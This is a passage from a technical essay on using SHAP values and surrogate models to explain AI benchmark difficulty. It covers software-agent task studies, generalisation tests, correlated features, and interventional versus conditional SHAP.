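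The measures also rank common features differently. In BEAR-Bench, domain and language have higher mean absolute SHAP values than reference-answer length, but reference-answer length has the largest average coefficient and the strongest correlation with correct answers. The average size of that correlation is 0.152, compared with 0.127 for domain and 0.119 for language.

The shape of the distributions is part of the reason. In a linear surrogate, mean absolute SHAP is the size of the coefficient times the average distance of the items from the mean. Domain splits the pages 468 to 532, so every item lies about one standard deviation from the mean. Lengths usually cluster near the average, with a few far above it. Their average distance is 0.80 standard deviations if they follow a bell curve and 0.74 if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Multiplying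 the average coefficients by these distances gives about 0.40 for domain, 0.34 for language and between 0.34 and 0.36 for reference-answer length. Domain moves into first place, and the other two are nearly tied.

The rest of the difference probably comes from averaging over models. The mean absolute SHAP values cover all sixteen regressions and ignore sign, so models that do better on science add to domain's score. The average coefficients cover thirteen regressions and keep the sign, so opposite effects cancel.

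The surrogate may depend on a feature even if its row is near the bottom of the plot. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model with two features whose real data points all lie on a ring. The model's output depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring. Interventional SHAP also uses combinations off the ring, where the model's outputs were chosen so that all the contributions cancel. Finding this example required an optimisation program, so an exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident. Analysts who want to drop a feature should still refit the surrogate without it and check whether the predictions get worse.

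### A study of 45,769 software tasks

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is one of the largest analyses of this kind. In each task, an AI agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to write a patch that passes the repository's tests. The data come from CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of attempts by one agent, the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B run in a program called OpenHands. After exclusions, the study covers 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved 32.5% of them.

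The surrogate uses 54 features, after the removal of nine that the others largely predicted:

- 13 describe the reference patch, such as the number of lines it deletes and the number of hunks, which are separate blocks of changed lines.
- 14 describe the repository, such as its number of files and top-level directories.
- 27 describe the wording of the prompt, such as its length and the number of pronouns per sentence.

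Al-Haque and Johnson trained several kinds of surrogate on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the remaining 9,154. For predicting whether at least one attempt would succeed, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees as LightGBM does, reached an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.750 for logistic regression. For predicting the share of successful attempts, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.41, compared with only 0.17 for a linear model. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that the relationship between the features and success is not linear, which seems right. The comparison doesn't show whether the features have curved effects or interact. A model that adds up one curve per feature would help tell these apart.

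They also retrained XGBoost on each group of features and each combination of groups, a procedure called ablation:

| Features used | Number | AUC, any success | R², share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13 | 0.846 | 0.375 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 0.350 |
| Prompt | 27 | 0.599 | 0.025 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 0.401 |
| Patch and prompt | 40 | 0.850 | 0.380 |
| Repository and prompt | 41 | 0.839 | 0.361 |
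| All | 54 | 0.863 | 0.406 |

The prompt features alone do little better than guessing, and they add almost nothing to the other features. The patch features and the repository features each predict well alone, but adding either group to the other raises the AUC by only about 0.02. The two groups must therefore provide mostly the same information.

The study presents the results as a way to estimate difficulty before running an agent. That works for people who build benchmarks, because they have a reference patch for every task. A developer with an unsolved issue doesn't have one, so the relevant row for them is "repository and prompt", with an AUC of 0.839. This figure may not carry over to a new repository, because the study split the data by task and the same repositories can appear in both training and test data.

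In the beeswarm plot, the top three rows are the number of deleted lines, the number of hunks and the average gap between hunks. All three have red dots on the left, so larger and more scattered patches are associated with failure. The same features rank highest whether the surrogate predicts at least one success, a majority of successes or the share of successes. This is reassuring because tasks with more attempts have more chances of at least one success, which could bias the first measure.

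The number of deleted lines has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.406 in log-odds, compared with 0.153 for the number of top-level directories, which ranks fourth. The average prediction is 0.73 in log-odds, or a 67% chance of success, and a contribution of −0.406 lowers that chance to 58%. The row for the gap between hunks also has a few dots near −2.5, which would lower it from 67% to about 15%. The plot shows these rare, large impacts, which an average would hide. Below row 10, the dots cluster near zero with no clear pattern of colour, and the highest-ranked prompt feature is in row 16.

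The top three features account for 29% of the total mean absolute SHAP, which is a lot for three features out of 54, but most of the total is spread across the other 51. Adding up rows is also a poor way to measure a group's effect. If two patch features contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to the same task, together they leave the prediction unchanged, but adding their absolute values gives 0.6. Ablation measures a group more directly. Removing all 13 patch features, including the top three, lowers the AUC only from 0.863 to 0.839, because the repository features can largely replace them. The high rows show which features this surrogate used, but it could have predicted almost as well from others.

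The study includes waterfall plots for the easiest and hardest tasks. The easiest, from the repository pygments, has a compact patch that changes the code in two places, and the surrogate predicts a 99.7% chance of success. Its contributions add up to about +5.1 in log-odds, and every patch and repository feature shown in the plot raises the prediction. The hardest, from nikola, has a predicted 1.3% chance of success, and its contributions add up to about −5.1. Its patch is only moderately large, and the second-largest negative contribution comes from the repository's many top-level directories.

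Al-Haque and Johnson present the nikola plot as an illustration of how patch and repository features interact. A waterfall plot can't separate interactions from the features' own effects, but the SHAP interaction values they also calculated can. One of the two strongest interactions is between the number of hunks and the number of top-level directories. The other is between two patch features, the gap between hunks and the number of deleted lines.

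### Does wording matter for middling tasks?

Al-Haque and Johnson argue that the prompt plays a role that the overall ranking does not show. They compared three groups of test tasks: the tenth with the highest predicted chances of success (easy), the tenth with the lowest (hard), and 575 "mid-band" tasks whose predicted chance was within five percentage points of the average, 68.5%. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest contributors for 70.3% of the mid-band tasks, 26.8% of the easy tasks and 6.8% of the hard ones. They conclude that difficulty is layered, and that the effect of wording becomes visible when the patch and the repository do not determine the outcome.

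The figure of 70.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because half of all the features describe the prompt. If the 54 features were in random order, the chance that none of the top five came from the prompt would be:

$$\frac{27\cdot 26\cdot 25\cdot 24\cdot 23}{54\cdot 53\cdot 52\cdot 51\cdot 50}\approx 0.026$$

A random ranking would therefore put at least one prompt feature in the top five about 97% of the time. Even in the mid-band, prompt features reach the top five less often than they would by chance.

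The way the study chose the three groups could by itself produce the differences between them, even though the same 27 prompt features were available in each. Tasks with predictions near the average have SHAP values that add up to almost zero, in this case between about −0.18 and +0.29 in log-odds. The median totals are +2.84 for the easy group and −3.76 for the hard group. Totals this large nearly always require large patch or repository contributions, while a total near zero does not.

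Suppose a surrogate model has no layers, and a task's structure adds −2, 0 or +2 to the log-odds while its wording independently adds −0.2 or +0.2. Wording is then the largest contributor in every task near the average, because structure adds 0 there, but never in the easy or hard tasks. This happens even though wording changes the log-odds by the same amount in every task.

Patch and repository contributions can also add up to little because they cancel, as when one is +1 and another is −1. Cancellation wouldn't move prompt features up the ranking, though, because the ranking ignores sign and both of these would stay above a prompt feature at 0.2. So the largest patch and repository contributions are probably smaller in the mid-band than in other tasks, or the prompt contributions are larger. The median ratio of the largest prompt contribution to the largest patch or repository contribution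 is 0.404 in the mid-band, 0.205 in easy tasks and 0.108 in hard ones. If prompt contributions were the same size everywhere, the largest patch or repository contribution in the mid-band would be roughly half as big as in easy tasks and a quarter as big as in hard ones. Selection could easily cause differences of that size. The study reports only the ratio, and the two sizes would have to be reported separately to show whether prompt contributions are larger in the mid-band.

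In percentage points, wording matters more for tasks of middling difficulty. A value of −0.20, the size of the second-largest contribution for a mid-band task from the sqlglot repository, lowers the chance of success by about four points for a task near the average and by far less for the easiest task. But the same is true of every feature, because contributions are measured in log-odds.

A better test would choose the middling tasks using a surrogate trained only on patch and repository features, then check whether adding the prompt features improves the predictions for those tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson report the ablation only for the whole test set, where the prompt features raise the AUC from 0.861 to 0.863. No single prompt feature stands out in the middling tasks either. The most frequent one, pronouns per sentence, is among the top five contributors in 11.1% of them.

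Even a clear negative result would apply only to these 27 measurements. They count grammatical structures that can make a sentence ambiguous, such as a pronoun with several possible referents. Al-Haque and Johnson point out that context often settles the meaning of such a sentence, and that a grammatically simple sentence can still have two readings that lead to different code. A prompt that omits a necessary detail could score well on all 27.

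## How well the surrogate model must predict

A task with a faulty prompt shows how much SHAP can leave out. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found that the prompt for one task from the web framework Django lacked necessary information. AI agents solved it in 9% of attempts. Krsteski and Meyer used information available before any attempt to predict a difficulty of 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the benchmark's average and 1 is one standard deviation harder. The actual difficulty was 1.46. The average prediction should be close to 0, so SHAP would divide only about 0.05 among the features, and the other 1.41 would not appear in any SHAP plot.

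Only a test on items that the surrogate has not seen can show whether it has learned a pattern that holds beyond its training data. Suppose the scores are coin flips. A deep decision tree can memorise its training items, so that each prediction equals the item's score. The efficiency property guarantees that an item's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so here they would account in full for every success and failure. On new items, the tree's AUC would be 0.5.

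Percentages of attribution also cover only the variation that the surrogate model can predict. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI systems find security flaws in code repositories, fits a linear regression with 67 features to the results of 27 systems on 500 tasks. The coefficients for repository structure carry 4.5 times as much weight as those for the category of language model. But R² is 0.241 on the data used for fitting and 0.192 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The ratio of 4.5 therefore compares two parts of the roughly one-fifth of the variation that the regression can predict, and the rest is unexplained.

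An association can be real even when the surrogate fits weakly. If a language model solves 55% of short items and 45% of long ones, a surrogate that predicts from length alone gets an AUC of 0.55 and an R² of 0.01. With enough items, we could be confident of the ten-point difference, and it might matter to someone choosing a model, but it would explain very little about which items the model fails. The fit a surrogate needs therefore depends on the claim. A small but reliable improvement over guessing can support the claim that the model fails more often on long items, but not the claim that it fails because of length and depth.

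### The base rate, length and repeated runs

The easiest baseline to beat is a surrogate that ignores the features and always predicts the average success rate. GPT-4o solved 71.3% of the items that Zhou and colleagues collected, so a surrogate for it needs an accuracy above 71.3% to beat this baseline. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about this research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure matches the AUCs in the paper, 0.882 and 0.870, which come from familiar tasks, so it seems to be an AUC mislabeled as an accuracy.

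A surrogate that uses only length is a tougher baseline, because longer items tend to have higher values on the other features too. If nine features predict no better than length alone, the analysis gives little reason to credit the other eight. A language model's difficulty rating is an even tougher baseline. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a surrogate using only that rating reached an average AUC of 0.729 on familiar data. A surrogate using their full set of features reached 0.838. That gap of 0.109 is a better measure of what the detailed features contribute than the full set's margin over 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

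There is also a ceiling. Language models often succeed and fail on the same item in different runs, and no property of the item can predict which will happen. If p is the chance of success on an item, the highest possible R² for scores from a single run is:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}$$

Var(p) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average random variation within an item. Suppose a model solves half the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The ceiling is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64, and a surrogate that predicted every item's chance of success exactly would have an AUC of 0.90. Running the benchmark twice gives an estimate of the ceiling, because the expected correlation between the scores of two independent runs equals this ratio. Averaging each item's score over several runs reduces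 the random variation and so raises the ceiling. With five runs per item, the ceiling in this example is 0.90.

Comparing the surrogate's fit with the ceiling set by chance shows how much of the unexplained variation is due to randomness. In the study of 45,769 software tasks, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for only 17.7% of the tasks. If every task had five attempts, chance could account for at most about 5% of the variation in success rates, but the best surrogate left 59% unexplained. Most of that 59% must therefore come from stable differences between tasks that the 54 features, or the surrogate, failed to capture.

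Zhou and colleagues list other obstacles to prediction, including lucky guesses, memorised items, sensitivity to phrasing, and mistakes by the language models that grade answers and label items. They argue that grading and labelling errors make their surrogates look worse than they are, which is plausible. But they also count memorisation as irreducible chance, which seems wrong because a model that has memorised an answer will probably get it right every time. A feature recording whether the item was in the model's training data would therefore improve the predictions.

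### Tests on new tasks and new benchmarks

A surrogate can fit one benchmark well because it has learned that benchmark's peculiarities. Testing it on another benchmark shows how much of what it learned is general.

Krsteski and Meyer ran this test on 17 benchmarks, which cover coding, mathematics, web navigation and other work. They estimated each task's difficulty by looking at which agents solved it, using 415,470 outcomes in total. To produce features for the surrogate, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then used five smaller language models to measure how unpredictable the next word was at each point in that text. The surrogate also received properties of the task description, information about the benchmark, and a numerical summary of the reasoning's content.

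The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks. It fell to 0.225 on a benchmark the surrogate had never seen, compared with 0.101 for length alone, so the features carry a little information that carries over to new benchmarks. In a separate comparison of surrogates, plain linear regression did best on unseen benchmarks. It ordered 60.2% of task pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

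In the same comparison, choosing a surrogate by its fit on familiar data would have favored the random forest, which had the highest correlation there (0.475) but the lowest on unseen benchmarks (0.130). Linear regression had correlations of 0.451 and 0.295. The results varied widely across unseen benchmarks, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, many published SHAP plots come from flexible tree models, and here the most flexible patterns carried over worst.

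AUC would have hidden most of this, because the data combine outcomes from many agents. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty gave an AUC of 0.806, and even difficulties estimated from the outcomes themselves reached only 0.937.

Zhou and colleagues obtained better results with features that describe what an item demands. Their collection, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They trained a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, using the 18 rubric scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They then compared these forests with surrogates that used the text of the question. One averaged standard numerical codes for its words, and the other was a small Llama model that they trained on the full text. The table gives AUCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the more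 accurate ones:

| What the surrogate uses | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rubrics and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most important of these features | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Average of word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text, read by a trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

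Two captions in the published supplement give 0.811 for new benchmarks and 0.747 for new tasks. The result tables in the 2025 preprint give 0.747 for new benchmarks and 0.810 for new tasks, so the labels in the captions are probably swapped.

On familiar data, the rubrics and the trained Llama model predict almost equally well. On new benchmarks, the rubrics lead by 0.055, and the word codes do worse than guessing. This is probably because vocabulary identifies a benchmark. A surrogate can learn that questions about molecules usually end in failure, which is useless or harmful on a benchmark without chemistry. The rubrics also predict less well on new benchmarks, especially for models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC drops from 0.853 to 0.710.

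GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models when it wrote the rubric scores itself. It still came first, with an AUC of 0.876, when Zhou and colleagues repeated the labelling with DeepSeek-V3, so its role as labeller doesn't seem to explain the result. The explanation may be that they had removed about 12% of the items because two grading models did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer, which could have made its remaining results easier to predict.

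### Guessability among the top features

Zhou and colleagues also ranked their features, but with permutation importance instead of SHAP. This method shuffles one feature's values among the items and measures how much worse the surrogate predicts. It depends on the actual scores, whereas SHAP depends only on the predictions. If a surrogate relies on a feature that is useless on new items, shuffling the feature among those items doesn't make the predictions worse, but SHAP still assigns it importance.

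Averaged over the language models, the top six features were:

1. how much the item requires a solver to judge the limits of its own knowledge
2. unguessability
3. knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics
4. abstraction and learning
5. logical reasoning
6. identifying relevant information

Unguessability is the chance that a random guess fails, so a question with ten options scores 90 out of 100. Its high rank means that the surrogates' predictions depend partly on question format, since even a model that knew nothing would do better on questions with four options than on open ones.

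A surrogate model that uses only unguessability, atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how much work it takes) reaches an AUC of 0.742 on familiar data, without any rubric for reasoning or knowledge. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks also measure things they don't claim to. But removing those three features from the full set lowers the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.827, so the other rubrics must contain much of the same information.

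The ranking also varies by model family. Logical reasoning ranked second for Llama, fifth for OpenAI's models, and outside the top ten for DeepSeek.

### When a feature works as a name tag

A random split can overstate how well a surrogate predicts, even within one benchmark. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification*, ran 105 configurations of AI agents that operate microscopes on 53 tests and trained a random forest to predict whether a run would pass. The AUC was 0.78 when they held out whole configurations but kept the same tests on both sides of the split, and 0.55 when they held out whole tests.

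The most important feature in the first version was the identity of the test. The forest had learned which tests were easy, which didn't help it predict results on a new test. The other features described only the agent, so none of them indicated how hard a new test would be.

An ordinary task feature can also act as a name tag, though less obviously. Suppose a benchmark takes 30 tasks from each of 100 repositories. Each repository has a different number of files, and some repositories are harder than others for reasons unrelated to their size. A tree model can use the file count to identify a repository and predict the success rate found in that repository's training tasks. With a random split, most of each repository's tasks are in the training data, so the surrogate predicts the rest well and SHAP attributes its predictions to file count. The beeswarm plot would look like evidence that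 size matters. If whole repositories were held out, the AUC would fall to about 0.5.

The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all items from one repository, document or template together in either the training set or the test set. It matters most for features that hardly vary within a group. A set of 100 repositories provides only about 100 independent observations of such a feature, however many tasks each repository supplies. Similarly, the vulnerability benchmark's repository features vary across 500 tasks, but its language model features vary across only 27 systems. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* warns that the two groups of features don't contribute comparable amounts of independent variation.

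The choice of held-out data depends on the claim. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts the results of coding agents, uses separate tests for new responses, new tasks and new benchmarks. Its test for new tasks holds out a random subset, so tasks from the same repository can appear in both the training and test sets. A random split is good enough for predicting more tasks of the same kind, but a claim that large repositories are hard for agents needs a test on repositories that were not in the surrogate's training data.

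### Equally good surrogates with different rankings

Usually, many different surrogates would pass these tests. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, if items with more steps are nearly always longer, one surrogate can use length and another the number of steps, and both will predict equally well. Each split in a tree model uses only one of these properties, and a few items can change which one.

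*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that a feature's importance can vary widely among models that perform almost as well as the best one. The problem is also known in genetics, where *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) examines how the settings researchers try determine which genes they report, even though the models are about equally accurate. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that random starting weights changed explanations more than other sources of randomness did, even among neural networks with similar performance.

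A small test set makes the problem worse because it can't distinguish good surrogates from slightly worse ones. With 200 test items, half of them solved, an AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04. Surrogates with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.67 could easily be equally good, and choosing the one with the higher AUC also means accepting its ranking of the features.

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with new random seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends separately changing the seed for training the model and the seed for estimating the SHAP values. It found that rerunning the same SHAP estimator on the same model and the same case could change even the top-ranked feature, including when the model was confident. This variation between reruns comes from sampling, so it does not affect the exact formula for linear models or TreeSHAP with fixed background data. Variation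 from the training seed affects any surrogate whose training involves randomness.

New seeds leave the data unchanged, so they can't show whether the ranking depends on a few unusual items. To check that, analysts can draw a new sample of items with replacement, refit the surrogate, and recompute the SHAP values, perhaps several hundred times. If the items come in groups, analysts should resample whole groups. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of chance in leaderboard results, shows that on some versions of SWE-bench, resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks changed which language models belonged to the leading group.

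Refitting a large surrogate can take a long time. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a shortcut that adds a few imaginary items to the ends of a tree's branches and calculates how much the SHAP values could change. The exact calculation works for a single tree, but extending it to the large collections of trees in most surrogates remains future work.

Mean absolute SHAP needs particular care because it can't be negative. Random errors in individual SHAP values may cancel in an ordinary average, but taking absolute values makes them add up. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the language model solves half of them, and a logistic regression includes a feature that has nothing to do with success. If the feature is normally distributed, chance alone gives it a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.04 in log-odds on average. One way to find this noise level is to add a column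 of random numbers to the data and see where it ranks. There is no good reason to rank features that don't score clearly higher than the random column.

A confidence interval would be more informative than a single bar, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reported that no method existed for constructing one for mean absolute SHAP, and set out to develop the necessary estimators. An interval based only on how much the SHAP values vary between test items is too narrow. As *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out, this calculation treats the trained model as fixed and leaves out the uncertainty from training it. The interval therefore describes a feature's importance to one surrogate, and another that predicts just as well might rank the feature differently.

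## Correlated task features and the division of credit

Task features are rarely independent. A deeper logic puzzle takes more words to describe, so depth and length rise together. Fewer people finish a harder programming exercise, so the number of solvers falls as the difficulty rating rises. One feature can even be the sum of two others, as when the number of changed lines in a patch is the number added plus the number deleted. When features are correlated, equally accurate surrogates can rely on different ones, and SHAP has to divide credit among them even though the data don't clearly determine the split. The split depends on the value function, which defines what the surrogate predicts when only some features are known.

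### Interventional and conditional SHAP

The two common value functions take the unknown features from different items:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the known features of the item being explained, and X for the features of a randomly drawn item. Interventional SHAP draws from all items in the benchmark, while conditional SHAP draws only from those that match the explained item on the known features. Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational".

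Suppose half the puzzles in a benchmark are deep and half are long, and the two features agree on 90% of the puzzles. Then 45% are long and deep, 45% are short and shallow, and each mixed type makes up 5%. A surrogate predicts a success rate of 0.9 for shallow puzzles and 0.3 for deep ones, and ignores length. Its average prediction is 0.6. For a long and deep puzzle, the value functions are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
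|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Length | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Depth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when length alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws the depth from all puzzles, half of which are deep. Conditional SHAP draws it from the long puzzles, 90% of which are deep, and gets 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Interventional SHAP therefore gives length 0 and depth −0.3. In conditional SHAP, length contributes −0.24 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.12. Depth contributes −0.3 if it comes first and −0.06 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.18. Conditional SHAP thus gives length 40% of the credit for this puzzle, although the surrogate never uses length.

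In a beeswarm plot of the conditional SHAP values, the row for length would have every long puzzle at −0.12 and every short one at +0.12. Length would account for 37% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. In a plot of the interventional values, every dot in that row would be at zero.

For a linear surrogate with two features, we can write down how much credit moves. If both features are in standard deviations from their averages, their correlation is ρ, and the expected value of each is a linear function of the other, then the conditional SHAP value of the first feature is:

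$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr)$$

The first term is the interventional value, and the second corrects for correlation. In the puzzle example, the correlation is 0.8 and the coefficients are 0 for length and −0.3 for depth, so length gets 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12.

### When length and depth always agree

Now suppose every deep puzzle is long and every shallow puzzle is short. Many surrogates then make identical predictions for every puzzle in the benchmark, and no test set can tell them apart. Interventional SHAP still gives each one a different explanation of the same long and deep puzzle:

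| Surrogate | Length | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only depth | 0 | −0.3 |
| Uses only length | −0.3 | 0 |
| Uses both equally | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Predicts 0.2 for short, deep puzzles and 1.0 for long, shallow ones | +0.05 | −0.35 |

The last surrogate would produce a plot in which length appears to make puzzles easier. Conditional SHAP gives −0.15 to each feature in all four cases. The even split comes from the symmetry condition, so its stability is not evidence that length and depth matter equally. Testing that would require puzzles in which the two features differ, which this benchmark lacks. Even if the features matched in 90% of puzzles, a set of 1,000 would have only 50 that are short and deep.

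The even split also depends on how many features the analyst lists. If the analyst lists length three times, as counts of characters, words and tokens, conditional SHAP gives −0.075 to each of the four features, and length gets three quarters of the credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in health data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit although the model didn't use it, and the other features became less important by comparison.

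### Explaining the surrogate or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function in 2017. Because that function is hard to compute, they then assumed that the features were independent, which turns it into the interventional value function. A citation of their paper therefore doesn't show which form a study used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) identifies the interventional form as TreeSHAP's.

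Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong. Their main example is a function that copies the first of two identical inputs. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second input, which the function ignores. They treat the model's inputs as values we can set by hand, and setting one doesn't change the others. Values for the unknown inputs should therefore be drawn from the whole data set, regardless of the known values.

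This is why the variant is called interventional, but the intervention changes only the surrogate's inputs. No one lengthens a puzzle and gives it to the language model again. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally irrelevant only if no intervention on it would change the distribution of the outcome. An interventional SHAP value of zero for length doesn't tell us whether longer puzzles would make the language model fail more often.

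*The many Shapley values for model explanation* raises a practical objection to conditional SHAP: its results are highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case where every puzzle has a different length, only the explained puzzle matches its own length, so knowing its length is equivalent to knowing all its features. If the same is true of every other feature, all the features get equal credit, and a column of random numbers would get the same share.

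In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treat the conditional values as the true ones and KernelSHAP as a poor approximation to them. They avoid the sparsity problem by relaxing the matching. One method gives training items less weight the further they are from the explained item on the known features, and the analyst has to choose how quickly the weight falls. If it falls fast, the result depends on a few items and is noisy, and if it hardly falls at all, the result is close to the interventional values. Another method fits a normal distribution to all the features and draws the unknown ones from it.

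The choice of approach can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied both approaches to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to their method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

Both teams also ran experiments, but each measured error against its own definition of the correct answer, so the results can't show which variant is better. In a simulation with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues measured error as distance from the conditional values and reported an average of 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 0.199 for their best method. Janzing and colleagues found smaller errors for interventional SHAP in linear models, but their correct answer was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional formula.

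Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what we want to explain. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what the bank's model responds to. The researchers took a logistic regression trained on data from the lender LendingClub and set each applicant's most important features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

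Their other experiment is more informative because the right answer doesn't come from either formula. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas one step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

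Benchmark studies resemble the gene experiment more than the loan one, because researchers don't care about the surrogate for its own sake and would accept another that predicts equally well. But in the gene experiment, conditional SHAP succeeded in producing a list of candidates for further testing. It can't identify which feature in a correlated pair matters, since length gets −0.12 in the puzzle example whether or not it affects the language model.

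Reporting both variants therefore seems best. A large difference between them shows that a feature's share depends on its correlation with other features. A small difference is less conclusive, because the surrogate that uses length and depth equally gives −0.15 to each in both variants, even though the data can't distinguish the two features.

### Puzzles that cannot exist

Suppose a word puzzle has two words and two clues. To compute the value function when only the number of words is known, interventional SHAP keeps the two words and takes the number of clues from another puzzle. The surrogate may then have to predict the success rate for a two-word puzzle with forty clues, which nobody could write. A linear regression extrapolates to this point and a decision tree applies its usual splits, but neither was trained on such puzzles. A high AUC doesn't show that these predictions are accurate,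 because the test set contains only real puzzles.

This also explains why the four surrogates in the table have different interventional SHAP values. They make the same predictions for every puzzle in the benchmark, so the differences come entirely from their predictions for short, deep puzzles and long, shallow ones, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

Conditional SHAP would avoid impossible items if we knew the joint distribution of the features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* points out that we usually don't, so the software has to estimate it. A poor estimate can still create impossible items. For example, a normal distribution fitted to a yes/no feature will produce values such as 0.4.

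*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) discusses a compromise that multiplies the prediction by the probability of the combination. A two-word puzzle with forty clues then contributes nothing, whatever the surrogate predicts for it. A feature is guaranteed a share of zero only if it affects neither the prediction nor the probability. The drawback is that the shares add up to a difference between two products of prediction and probability instead of a difference between two predictions, so a puzzle can get a large total just because it is common.

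### Did leaked solutions explain 37.4% of a model's performance?

Barbero Jiménez's 2024 study, an early example of this kind of analysis, examined the common worry that language models may have seen benchmark solutions during training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted about 14,300 exercises from the programming site Codewars in eight languages, from Python to COBOL. Barbero Jiménez attributed 46.6% of the model's performance to difficulty, 37.4% to leaked solutions and 16% to the programming language.

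The surrogate was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features much as a logistic regression does. It predicted success or failure with 74.88% accuracy. XGBoost reached 74.91%, so he kept the simpler model. He then added up the absolute conditional SHAP values of each feature over all attempts and sorted the features into three groups:

| Group | Features | Share |
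|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Codewars difficulty rank; share of people who finish the exercise, overall and in the same language | 46.6% |
| Solution leakage | Days since publication; number of people who have finished the exercise, overall and in the same language | 37.4% |
| Programming language | The language used; its number of code uploads to the site GitHub; its rank on GitHub | 16% |

None of these features records whether a solution was in the training data. The number of finishers is a proxy for this, because more finishers can post more copies of their solutions.

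He knew the features were correlated but kept them because the share of people who finish an exercise might show how hard it is within its rank, and the number who finish might show how widely its solution has spread. He chose conditional SHAP because it handles correlated features, but it does so by sharing credit among them, which here includes sharing it between the groups he wanted to compare.

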